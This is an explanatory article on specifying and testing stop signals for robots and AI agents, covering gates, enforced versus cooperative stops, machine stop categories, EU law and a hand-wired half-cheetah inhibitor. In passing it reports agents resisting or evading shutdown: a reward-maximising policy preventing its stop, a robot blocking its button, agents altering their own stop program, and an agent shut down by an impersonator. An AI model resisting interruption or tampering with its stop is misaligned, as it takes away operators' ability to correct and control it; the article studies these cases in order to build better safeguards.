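# Building and testing a stop signal that halts a running agent without relying on reward

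## What a stop signal is and what it means to specify it without reward

A stop signal is an input that someone outside a machine sets to make it halt while it is running. The emergency button on an industrial robot sends one, as does the key combination that ends a runaway program. Stopping a conveyor belt mostly means cutting the current. An agent, a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, is harder to stop because its next move comes from a decision rule that may have taken long training to form. The engineer has to decide how the signal will enter that rule or bypass it.

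An inhibitor signal is an input from outside the agent whose active value means "stop". For example, a simulated two-legged robot running over a flat floor might receive the positions of its limbs and an inhibitor signal at every time step. The signal stays at 0 while the robot may run and changes to another value when somebody wants it to stop. *Self Reward Design with Fine-grained Interpretability* (Tjoa and Guan, 2021) describes a similar controller for a simulated half-cheetah, a two-legged running figure, that should run while its inhibitor input is 0 and stand still when the input is 2.

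### Policies, rewards and the usual way to get a stop

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the loop that such a robot follows. The agent keeps an internal state $z_t$, roughly a summary of what it has observed up to time $t$. Its policy $\pi$, the decision rule, turns that state into an action, $a_t = \pi(z_t)$. The environment returns a new observation, the agent updates its state, and the loop repeats. For the running robot, an action is a set of forces at the joints. The policy is typically a neural network, a long formula whose adjustable numbers (its weights) determine which forces follow from which limb positions.

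Writing such a rule by hand is notoriously difficult, as Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, points out. The designer has to build detectors that make sense of many streams of sensor data, and then find a good mapping from what they detect to motor commands. So designers usually train the policy: an algorithm adjusts the weights, little by little, in response to feedback. In reinforcement learning the feedback is a reward, a number that scores each step, and the agent's goal in Murphy's notation is the largest expected sum of rewards,

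$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the average runs over everything that might happen when the robot follows $\pi$ from its starting state $s_0$.

A designer who trains a robot with rewards and wants it to stop on command will usually change how it earns points. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for every step in which it moves forward. The designer now subtracts $c$ points for every step in which it moves while the signal is on, and the signal is on for a fraction $p$ of all training steps. A robot that ignores the signal averages $1 - pc$ points per step, while one that halts at once averages $1 - p$. Halting therefore scores higher only if $c$ is greater than 1, and the difference is $p(c-1)$. If the signal is on in one step out of a thousand and the penalty is 2, halting gains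 0.001 points per step, a tiny difference for the training algorithm to follow compared with the roughly 1 point per step for running well.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes between a reward function and a performance function. The reward function is the score that the agent observes and learns from. The performance function measures what the designer actually wants and is hidden from the agent. "Stand still when told" belongs to the performance function. The agent receives only a penalty that stands in for it, and the designer hopes that training will turn the penalty into the behaviour. Training can instead produce behaviour the designer did not intend. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) recalls an agent that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing, although nobody had sent it a stop signal.

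When the stop is specified through reward, as is usual, the robot earns no running reward for any step it spends at rest. The designer therefore has to add a penalty for not stopping that outweighs the lost reward, and a penalty that large may also teach the robot to run slowly all the time. A policy that maximises total reward may even score higher by preventing the stop.

### Fixing the stop by structure, rule or enforcement

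Reward-free specification means that the designer fixes the stopping behaviour by structure, rule or enforcement, rather than through a reward that the agent maximises. The term applies only to the stop, so a robot that learned to run from millions of rewarded steps can still have a reward-free stop.

Designers resort to reward because they can't write down how to run, but they can often write down how to stop, which is the reason to treat the stop separately. For many machines, stopping means "zero force at every joint" or "issue no further commands". However, a robot in mid-stride that receives zero force at every joint will probably fall over, and bringing it upright to a standstill takes balance, which may be about as hard to write down as running.

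One way to specify a stop signal without reward is to wire it into the policy network. The designer adds an input for the inhibitor signal and sets the weights by hand so that an active value suppresses the joint commands. The halt then follows from the network's arithmetic, provided that the suppressing connection outweighs everything else driving the joints at that moment.

A gate is a component between the policy and the motors. The policy computes its action as usual, signal or no signal, and while the signal is active the gate throws that action away and sends a substitute. Orseau and Armstrong give this a compact form. Their own aim was to keep interruptions from distorting what an agent learns, but the formula describes gates in general:

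$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a_t \mid h_{<t}) = \theta_t I(h_{<t})\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a_t \mid h_{<t}) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(h_{<t})\big)\,\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$$

The left side is the probability that the gated agent takes action $a_t$ after the history $h_{<t}$ of everything it has done and observed. On the right, $\pi$ is the agent's ordinary policy and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the interruption policy, a substitute that might steer the robot away from a cliff or "immediately stop any motion". The function $I$ lies between 0 and 1 and determines whether the situation calls for an interruption, for instance because an operator sent a particular signal by remote control. The factor $\theta_t$ caps the probability of interrupting. When $I$ and $\theta_t$ both equal 1, the term with $\pi$ vanishes, so the ordinary policy has no effect on the action.

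The remaining option is for whatever runs the agent to enforce the stop. A simulation is a program that repeatedly gets an action from the policy and passes it to a physics engine, so the experimenter can stop the simulated robot by exiting that loop. With a physical robot, the experimenter can cut the power. For an agent built on a language model, the stop is enforced by the harness, the program that carries out the model's tool calls (such as requests to run a command or open a web page) and feeds the results back. Once the harness stops carrying out calls, the agent can no longer affect the world, even if the model keeps producing text.

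Wiring and gating can produce the same output. A unit in the network's last layer that multiplies every joint command by zero has the same effect as a gate that replaces the commands with zeros. They differ in whether later training can change them. If the training algorithm adjusts a component's weights, that component is part of the policy and may drift from the designer's settings, whereas a gate stays as the designer set it.

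Teaching an agent to stop by demonstration is a borderline case. Santana explains that in imitation learning, an expert shows the agent how to perform a task, and the algorithm trains on the difference between the demonstration and the agent's behaviour. Someone could teach a robot to stop this way without using reward. But the stop would still be a learned behaviour, only as reliable as the robot's imitation of the expert, and nothing in the system's structure would guarantee it. It is better to count it as a trained stop that doesn't use reward.

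"Reward-free" also has a different, established meaning in reinforcement-learning theory. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) split learning into two phases. During exploration, the agent moves through its environment without a reward function and records what it observes. During planning, it is given a reward function and must compute a near-optimal policy from those recordings, without further access to the environment. Their algorithm can do this for any number of reward functions, but the number of trial runs it needs grows by an extra factor equal to the number of states in the environment, compared with learning for a single reward fixed in advance. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the term more broadly for any exploration that ignores external reward when choosing where to explore.

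All of that concerns how an agent gathers data. An agent that had explored by the method of Jin and colleagues would still need a reward function before it could pursue any particular task. A designer who wanted it to halt on a signal would have to write the halt into that function, so the stop would depend on reward as much as before.

### Cooperative and enforced stops

A cooperative stop works only if the policy itself responds to the signal. In an enforced stop, something outside the policy halts the agent regardless of what the policy outputs. Typing "stop" to a language-model agent is a cooperative stop, while killing its process is an enforced one.

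Here, "cooperative" means only that the halt passes through the policy. A wired stop, which uses a handful of hand-set weights, is cooperative, and so is a stop that the designer trained with penalties, while gates and power switches are enforced. Specifying a stop without reward therefore does not by itself make it enforced. Wiring keeps the stop from competing with the points for running, but the stop still depends on the network to produce the halt in every pose the robot gets into.

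Recent guidance for AI agents strongly favors enforcement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines interruptibility as the ability of human operators to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, without the agent being able to tamper with the means of doing so. It advises developers to build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the system on which the agent runs. It also cites advice from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority that kill switches for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, should run on a separate control plane, for example in the infrastructure layer.

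The condition about tampering matters because whether a stop is "outside the policy" depends on what the agent can reach. The simulated robot can't alter the loop that runs it, since its only actions are forces at its joints. A software agent with broad access to its own computer may be able to alter the program that is supposed to stop it. If it can, the stop isn't really enforced. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on designing agents that permit their own shutdown, warns that for an advanced agent the problem isn't as simple as writing a shutdown function into its code.

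### What "reliable" can mean

The reliability of a stop can refer to whether the signal arrives, whether the agent responds to it, or whether the response brings the agent safely to rest. Each of these can fail separately, and the failures compound. If 99% of signals arrive, the agent responds to 99% of those, and 99% of the responses end safely, the whole chain works about 97% of the time.

A stop signal can fail to arrive because cables break and networks drop messages. *Enter the Matrix* (2017), a proposal for keeping learning agents interruptible, describes a robot that, while working, performs an action that blocks access to its big red button. Simulations mostly don't test arrival, because the experimenter sets the inhibitor value directly and the signal always gets through. A perfect record in such a simulation is therefore no evidence that the signal would arrive reliably outside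 the simulation.

Whether the agent responds to the stop signal is a separate question from whether the signal is active. In Orseau and Armstrong's formula, $\theta$ and $I$ describe how likely the agent is to be interrupted once a human has pressed the button, not how likely the human is to press it, so they belong to the agent rather than its environment. With $I$ at 1 and the cap $\theta$ at 0.9, the agent follows its ordinary policy in one step out of ten while the operator is pressing the button. Orseau and Armstrong accept this for a time because interrupting too often can keep a learning agent from exploring enough, but they require the cap to rise to 1 in the long run. An operator watching a robot near a ledge might not accept even temporary lapses.

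Specifying a stop signal also involves deciding what state the machine should be left in. Under the European Union's AI Act (text as of 27 July 2026, from the European Commission's *Article 14* page), the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Halting the system is therefore not enough if it is left in an unsafe state. *Enter the Matrix* likewise explains "interruptible" as covering both agents that someone halts and agents that someone manually steers away from danger, which allows for cases where stopping immediately would be wrong. Casper and colleagues make whoever controls the execution environment responsible for reverting an agent's effects where necessary, since a software agent that halts partway through a job can leave problems behind.

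A stop signal that is strong on one of these counts can be weaker on another. Cutting the power makes it almost certain that a running robot will respond, but it also disables the motors the robot needs to stay on its feet.

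## Deciding what counts as having stopped

The requirement "stop when the signal comes on" is too vague to test. If a running robot slows to a crawl four seconds after the signal, stands for a while and then takes a step, two engineers watching the recording could disagree about whether it stopped. To prevent that, the requirement must specify before the test the signal, the deadline, the halt state, how long the robot must hold that state, and what permits a restart.

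The stop signal is a particular value at a particular place. In a simulation, the inhibitor input changes from 0 to 2, and the clock starts at that time step. On a physical robot, the clock could start when the operator presses the button or when the message reaches the controller, and a slow wireless link can noticeably separate the two. The requirement should also name who may send the signal. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people interrupt dangerous machines, describes a software agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator privileges on the orders of a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's.

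Physics limits how short the deadline can be. Perez notes that no rule can shorten the time a train needs to brake, so regulators set speed limits and spacing that leave enough room. A robot that runs at 2 metres per second and brakes evenly over half a second travels another half metre before it stops. If there might be a ledge 30 centimetres ahead, the designer has to lower the top speed or improve the braking, because setting a shorter deadline won't make the robot stop sooner.

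The halt state is a list of measurable conditions. If a robot should stop on its feet, the list needs limits on torso height and joint speed as well as forward speed, because a robot lying on its back and kicking also has a forward speed of zero. For a language-model agent, the list also has to cover running tools and any helper agents it has started.

An agent can stop completely and then start again, so a definition of stopping should include how long the halt must hold. This is easy to forget. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. According to Perez, he applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on its air brakes. A fire broke out in the locomotive, and the firefighters followed the railway's instructions and shut it down, which left nothing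 to supply the air brakes. The pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and 47 people died.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX illustrates the conditions for a restart. In March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered the fleet grounded immediately, but let aircraft already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing". The order set no date for the fleet's return, and the agency lifted it in November 2020, after specifying the corrective work that every aircraft needed before flying again. Factory machines have simpler rules. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* explains that under NFPA 79, an American standard for industrial machinery, a machine stopped by cutting its power needs a reset before it can run again.

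### A formula for a moving body

For a moving body, everything except the restart fits into one line. Let $v_t$ be the body's velocity at step $t$, and suppose the signal comes on at step $t_{\text{on}}$ and goes off at step $t_{\text{off}}$. The requirement is

$$|v_t| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } t \text{ with } t_{\text{on}} + T \le t < t_{\text{off}}$$

where $T$ is the deadline in steps and $\varepsilon$ is the speed below which the body counts as still. The stopping latency is the smallest $k$ such that the speed stays below $\varepsilon$ at every step from $t_{\text{on}} + k$ until the signal goes off. The robot passes if its latency is at most $T$.

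Here is an invented trace with ten steps per second, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ metres per second and $T = 5$ steps. Negative values mean the robot is moving backwards.

| Step | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | off | on | on | on | on | on | on | on | on | on | on | off |
| Velocity (m/s) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.60 |

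The robot's speed first drops below 0.1 at step 13, three steps after the signal. A tester who only checked whether it ever got that slow in time would record a pass. But the robot is rocking, and at step 14 it moves backwards at 0.30. The rocking is within the requirement because the deadline is step 15, but the stumble at step 18 breaks it. The robot stays below 0.1 only from step 19 onwards, so its latency is 9 and it fails.

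If $\varepsilon$ were 0.2, the same trace would pass with a latency of exactly 5. The tester therefore has to choose $\varepsilon$ before looking at any traces. The robot also starts moving again at step 20, as soon as the signal ends. That is fine if the end of the signal permits a restart, but it is a violation if the robot was supposed to wait for a separate command.

The formula has some loopholes. If the operator taps the button for only three steps, the signal ends before the deadline and the formula requires nothing. The usual remedy is a latch, which keeps the signal on until someone resets it. A robot that creeps at 0.09 metres per second would pass indefinitely while covering 5.4 metres every minute, so the requirement also needs a limit on how far the body may move after the deadline. A broken robot that never moves would pass every time, so any test of the stop also has to check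 that the robot runs properly while the signal is off.

### When cutting the power is not a safe halt

A vehicle that loses power coasts. If it is travelling at 20 metres per second and friction slows it by 0.5 metres per second each second, it rolls for 40 seconds and covers 400 metres. Braking at ten times that rate would stop it in 40 metres. The moving parts of stationary machines also coast, on a smaller scale. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a help page for its machine controllers, warns people to stay out of the zone of operation while an axis coasts down.

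Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains that cutting power usually makes a factory arm safe, but it can make a walking humanoid lose its balance and fall, which can be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. Perez describes how the running process in a chemical plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check, so an abrupt shutdown can cause the release that the operators were trying to prevent.

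IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore distinguishes between three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page from a maker of robot arms, summarises them:

- Category 0 removes power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the robot to a controlled stop and then removes power.
- Category 2 brings the robot to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

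A category 0 stop is attractive because few things have to work for it to succeed. A switch opens and cuts power to the motors, whatever the software is doing. The drawback is that nothing controls the machine while it comes to rest, which is why Schneider Electric calls this an uncontrolled stop.

Category 1 uses the motors to brake but still leaves the machine unable to start itself. According to *Protective stop and emergency stop*, part of the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, the motors bring the robot to a stop and the controller cuts their power after about one second. The weakness is that the halt depends on working motors and a working controller during that second. Schneider Electric's definitions page describes the controlled braking phase as "not safety-relevant", so the protection has to come from the power cut.

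Category 2 lets the machine hold its position and resume quickly, which is convenient when an operator only wants to pause it. But the motors remain live, and a faulty controller could set the machine moving again. According to *Stop Category*, a page by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, engineers may use categories 0 and 1, but not category 2, to shut a machine down in the event of danger.

That restriction is awkward for a robot that must balance. To stand still, it needs powered motors making constant small corrections, so a stop that keeps it upright is category 2. Both categories allowed in an emergency end with the power off. The robot could kneel or sit before the power goes, which would be a category 1 stop with a stable final pose. This works as long as the robot can still control its legs. If the leg controller has failed, the robot will fall whichever of the three categories is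 used, and the designer can only keep people out of the area where it might land.

### Standards for robots that must balance

Until recently, no international standard dealt with this problem in factories. A project proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, lists what the existing ones leave out. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes machines that actively balance. ISO 10218, for industrial robots, doesn't address the risks of robots moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial settings.

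The proposal led to ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers robots, on legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, an early stage at which national experts comment on the text. ISO plans a second part on integrating such robots into workplaces. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a parallel European project that began on 9 January 2026.

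Humanoid robots pose another difficulty besides balance. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, an engineer named Wise points out that mobile factory robots stay safe mainly by keeping their distance from people and stopping when someone comes too close. A humanoid's job is to touch things, so it can't follow "stop before contact" as a general rule. The condition that triggers its stop may be as hard to define as the halt state.

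ISO's revision of its service-robot standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached the approval phase by June 2026. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, reports that the new ISO 10218 series calls for a safety function for the normal stop as well as the emergency stop. That seems sensible, since people probably use the normal stop far more often and come to rely on it.

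### Stopping by presence or by absence

So far the stop signal has been something that appears, such as a button press or a value of 2. A designer can instead make the machine run only while it receives permission. With a dead-man's switch, for example, the operator holds down a lever, and the machine stops when the operator lets go. The software equivalent is a heartbeat, a short message sent at regular intervals, and the machine stops if the message doesn't arrive.

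If the machine stops when a signal appears, a cut wire leaves it running, and nobody notices until they press the button and nothing happens. If the wire has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking on any given day and someone tests it every 30 days, a break goes unnoticed for about 15 days on average, so the button doesn't work roughly 1.5% of the time. If the machine instead stops when a signal disappears, a cut wire stops it, which prompts someone to investigate.

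Tjoa and Guan's half-cheetah controller treats an inhibitor input of 0 as "run", so it stops only when a stop signal is present. This makes no difference in simulation, but on a physical robot, a disconnected input could easily read as 0, and the robot would keep running. Reserving 0 for "stop" and using another value for "run" would avoid this with almost no effort.

Railways and process plants adopted stopping by default long ago. Perez cites the Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898, under which a driver whose train ran over a small warning explosive on the rail had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal. Process plants are usually designed to move towards a safe state when they lose power or signal, though Perez notes that the relevant standard doesn't require this.

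Proposals for controlling AI chips follow the same logic. A chip would work only while a manufacturer or regulator kept renewing its licence, so it would stop by default. Perez points out that the value of this arrangement depends on who decides whether to renew the licence and on what evidence.

A robot that stops when its heartbeat signal goes missing will sometimes stop when it shouldn't. A heartbeat sent ten times a second over an eight-hour day makes 288,000 messages. If the network loses one message in a thousand, a robot that halts after a single missing message will make about 288 false stops a day. Waiting for two missing messages in a row reduces that to about one false stop every three and a half days, and waiting for three reduces it to one in roughly nine years. Each extra message delays the stop by a tenth of a second. These figures assume that losses are independent, but real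 networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so the true rate of false stops would be higher.

How much a false stop matters depends on the halt state. A conveyor belt that stops needlessly loses some production, but a humanoid that collapses whenever the wireless link drops is a hazard. Stopping when the signal is absent therefore makes sense only if the machine has a safe state to stop in.

False stops do have the benefit of exposing faults. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the plant's emergency shutdown controllers. According to Perez, they discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

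Stopping by presence also produces false stops, because people press buttons they shouldn't. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. The opposite failure, when nobody presses the button, is worse. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and for more than twenty minutes riders walked past without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes.

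A machine can have both kinds of signal. A missing heartbeat usually means a network problem, so it could start a gentle, controlled stop, while the button could trigger the fastest stop the machine can withstand.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's "stop" button rule, Article 14(4)(e), contains only part of what a testable requirement needs. It names a signal and a halt state, but Perez notes that the Act neither defines a "safe state" nor describes how a system reaches one. The rule sets no deadline for halting, no length of time the system must stay halted and no condition for restarting. Perez finds deadlines elsewhere in the Act, but they are measured in days. A company must report a serious incident within fifteen days, or ten if someone has died, and must correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules within fifteen working days.

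The provider, the company that supplies the system, must build the stop. Under Article 26(5), the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Perez observes that no public authority may press the stop button itself.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law that entered into force on 27 July. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

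Perez argues more broadly that lawmakers picture a single red button, when the machines they regulate need four different kinds of stop. Anyone present can trigger a simple stop, like the escalator's, and doing so is usually safe. A chemical plant needs a sequenced stop, with trained operators shutting it down in a set order. A railway needs a networked stop, because halting one train affects the others on the line. AI agents need a distributed stop, because different companies may control the model, its tools and the servers, and halting one part can leave the rest running. Perez adds that a capable agent, unlike a train or a chemical reaction, may also work against the stop.

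Even a working stop signal can go wrong if the sender gets no reply. On current trains in Britain, an alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver without applying the brakes, so that the train can carry on to a platform. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and saw nothing happen, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. A stop requirement could reasonably include an acknowledgement to the sender.

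Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something. The forty include thirteen American state laws on companion chatbots, and counting those as one entry would make the result seven out of twenty-eight. Some of the binding requirements are fairly modest. California's AI Transparency Act qualifies because it requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output.

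Only three of the seven provide a way to stop a running system: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and a South Korean law on information services. The Korean law lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. None of the forty documents gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

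### How often anyone stops a harmful system

To find out what happens in practice, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. He set 80 aside to develop the coding scheme and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. He then excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. Where the models disagreed, he applied rules he had fixed before resolving the disagreements.

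In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers were responsible for 209 of the 241 stops, and only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system. Perez found only two cases of a system resisting being stopped, one of them a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022.

The 80% figure depends heavily on what counts as a stop. Perez doesn't count a withdrawal that follows a completed harm. He recorded no stop when a security robot hit a small child in a California shopping mall in 2016, even though the mall docked its robots within days. But he did record one when Uber suspended its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Perhaps the difference is that Uber halted a continuing programme, but the distinction is hard to see. His definition also doesn't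 require a stop to happen within seconds. He counts Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay within a day, although a day would be too slow for a robot near a ledge.

The database skews the result because it is unlikely to include stops that quietly prevented harm. The coding is also uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, but on whether a stop would have been feasible in only 60%. Perez also checked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding in five.

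Among the incidents where no stop was used, Perez judged that one was available in 340 and possible but missing in 632. He concluded that 506 of those 632 lacked legal authority rather than technology. Much of that result comes from a coding rule that treats deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. But of the 35 cases involving systems that acted largely on their own, the kind a stop signal usually controls, 30 lacked the technical means.

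Even there, the missing technology was sometimes hazard detection rather than a stop mechanism. Perez's main examples are the mall robot and a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that its cameras hadn't distinguished from the bright sky. In both cases, the brakes may well have worked, but nothing triggered them because a way to detect the hazard in time didn't yet exist.

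## Wiring a stop input into a hand-designed controller

Tjoa and Guan built a stop input into a controller whose connections they had set by hand, and tested it on the half-cheetah in MuJoCo, a physics engine that researchers often use to test controllers. Their main aim was to show that people can design a neural network in which every neuron has an understandable meaning, and they describe the stop as an additional feature. The first version of their paper covered two toy problems, a fish looking for food and a robot crossing a grid. They added the half-cheetah in the revised version, which *Scientific Reports* published in January 2023.

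Most people who work with the half-cheetah train it with a reward. Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, the documentation for a common version of the task, describes a two-dimensional robot with nine body parts and eight joints. At every step, the controller sends six numbers between −1 and 1, each setting the torque (turning force) at one joint. The reward is positive for moving forward and negative for moving backward, so it doesn't teach the robot to stop.

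### Making the half-cheetah run

Tjoa and Guan worked in numbered stages. In stage 0 they used no neural network at all. By trial and error, they found two commands that make the body run when a program repeats them in turn:

$$[0,\,0,\,0,\,-2s,\,0,\,0] \ \text{ for 25 steps, then } \ [-s,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,0] \ \text{ for 25 steps}$$

The six places stand for the back thigh, back shin, back foot, front thigh, front shin and front foot, and $s$ sets the strength. The first command swings the front thigh forward and the second swings the back thigh, so a full cycle takes 50 steps. This is open-loop control, which means the commands follow a fixed schedule whatever the body is doing.

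A controller for running is usually hard to write by hand, so it is surprising that so little is enough. The result doesn't seem to be a fluke, because araffin's short program *Minimal implementation to solve the HalfCheetah env using open-loop oscillators* (last active in May 2024) also drives the half-cheetah with rhythms that ignore its pose. However, Tjoa and Guan warn that they chose the 25 steps and the frame rate of 15 per second arbitrarily, and that other settings might give different results.

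In stage 1, they applied different torques to the half-cheetah's thighs, let the body settle, and saved the resting positions of its parts for the next stage. The half-cheetah starts a short distance above the ground, drops, and comes to rest on its front and rear legs.

Stage 2 turns those positions into neurons that detect whether the body is standing. The neurons use what Tjoa and Guan call a selective activation function:

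$$\sigma(x) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert x \rVert^2 + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number, unrelated to the speed limit that defines a halt. The output is 1 when the input is exactly 0 and shrinks as the input moves away from 0 in either direction. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an input of 0.1 gives 0.5 and an input of 0.3 gives 0.1.

The toy fish is the easiest example of how this is useful. The fish sees three blocks of water, each with a value of 0.5 if it holds food and 0 if it doesn't. A "food here" neuron subtracts 0.5 from the value of the nearest block and applies $\sigma$. If the block holds food, the input to $\sigma$ is 0 and the neuron outputs 1. If it doesn't, the input is −0.5 and the output is about 0.04. The designer could work out the weights on paper, so this neuron didn't need training.

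A stable-pose neuron compares the body's current position $x$ with the saved resting position $p$ and outputs $\sigma((x-p)^2)$. One such neuron, xS, covers the horizontal coordinates of the body parts relative to the torso, and another, zS, covers the vertical ones. If the formula is taken literally, the difference enters as a fourth power, because $\sigma$ squares its input again. Small wobbles then barely lower the output. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a difference of 0.1 still gives 0.99, while a difference of 0.5 gives 0.14.

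Each neuron's inverse, $1 - \text{xS}$ or $1 - \text{zS}$, is high when the body is away from its resting pose. To test all four, Tjoa and Guan let the half-cheetah drop and stand until step 250, then powered its front thigh. As the leg swung forward, xS and zS fell and their inverses rose.

In stage 3, they connected the four neurons to the six actuators, the simulated motors at the joints, through a fully connected layer, in which every input has a weighted connection to every output. They wanted to reproduce the alternating swing of stage 0 using the body's pose instead of the clock. They don't describe each step of the cycle, but presumably the stable-pose neurons drive one thigh, which moves the body out of its resting pose, and the inverses then drive the other. A function they call *momentum* holds each set of forces for 25 steps before the network computes the next one.

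The plots for this stage show the half-cheetah moving forward while the heights of its body parts rise and fall in a regular pattern. The regularity matters as much as the progress because it means the half-cheetah wasn't tripping or leaving the ground.

Stage 4 adds a backswing neuron, BS, whose value determines how far the hind thigh swings. Tjoa and Guan tried several magnitudes, and the half-cheetah ran stably with all of them and slightly faster with some.

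### Adding the inhibitor

Tjoa and Guan suggest that their method could ideally handle more complex problems if the designer can list the tasks and match each state of the robot to a task, and if no state requires contradictory actions. A stop command violates the last condition if the network receives only the pose. A half-cheetah in mid-stride should swing its next leg if it may run and come to rest if it may not, but the network receives the same input in both cases. Making the inhibitor an input removes the contradiction, because mid-stride with the inhibitor at 0 and mid-stride with the inhibitor at 2 are then different states.

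The inhibitor reaches the network through a neuron called iN. Tjoa and Guan don't explain in words how iN computes its output or what weights carry that output to the actuators. These details matter to anyone copying the design, because the two activation functions in the paper would treat a faulty signal very differently.

Suppose iN is a selective neuron that reacts to the value 2, as the fish's neuron reacts to 0.5. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, its output is 1 when the inhibitor is exactly 2, but only 0.2 when the inhibitor is 1.8 and about 0.01 when it is 3. A signal slightly too weak or rather too strong would barely activate iN, and the robot would keep running.

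The alternative, which they call a threshold activation, is $\tanh(\text{LeakyReLU}(x))$. For positive inputs this is just $\tanh(x)$, which rises with the input and levels off at 1. Inhibitor values of 0, 1 and 2 give 0, 0.76 and 0.96, which may be why they use 2 for "stop" instead of 1. On a physical robot, the threshold is the better choice because any strong signal counts as a command to stop.

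The output of iN still has to stop the actuators. It can subtract from their drive or multiply that drive by zero, but the two methods don't give the same guarantee. Either way, the stop signal passes through the network, so this is a cooperative stop.

The half-cheetah's body makes the rest of the job fairly easy. Unlike a humanoid, it can stand with its motors off, as it did in stage 2, and it can't tip sideways because it is two-dimensional. "Zero force at every joint" therefore almost fully describes its halt, although it could still pitch forward if it lost drive at full speed.

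If the resting pose triggers the next swing, as the design of stage 3 suggests, then a half-cheetah that has just stopped is in the pose that makes the network start running. The inhibition has to outweigh that drive for as long as the halt lasts. Once the inhibitor returns to 0, the body starts running again without a reset.

### How long the stop could take

The *momentum* function holds the forces constant for 25 steps at a time. If iN can affect the actuators only when the network computes new forces, a stop command that arrives just after one of these updates has to wait for the next. The stopping latency is then

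$$L = w + b$$

where $w$ is the wait for the next update, anywhere from 0 to 24 steps, and $b$ is the time the body needs to come to rest afterwards. If the command is equally likely to arrive at any point between updates, $w$ averages 12 steps.

At 15 steps per second, the longest wait is 1.6 seconds and the average is 0.8. A robot running at 2 metres per second would cover up to 3.2 metres before the command had any effect. The wait would be shorter if the simulation takes several steps per frame, as many do. Tjoa and Guan say only that the frame rate affects the size of the time step.

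A delay like this can make a stop fail a test even when every part works as designed. Suppose the body needs 10 steps to come to rest and the deadline is 25 steps. The robot meets the deadline only if $w$ is 15 or less, which is true for 16 of the 25 possible arrival times. It is late for the other 9, or 36% of commands.

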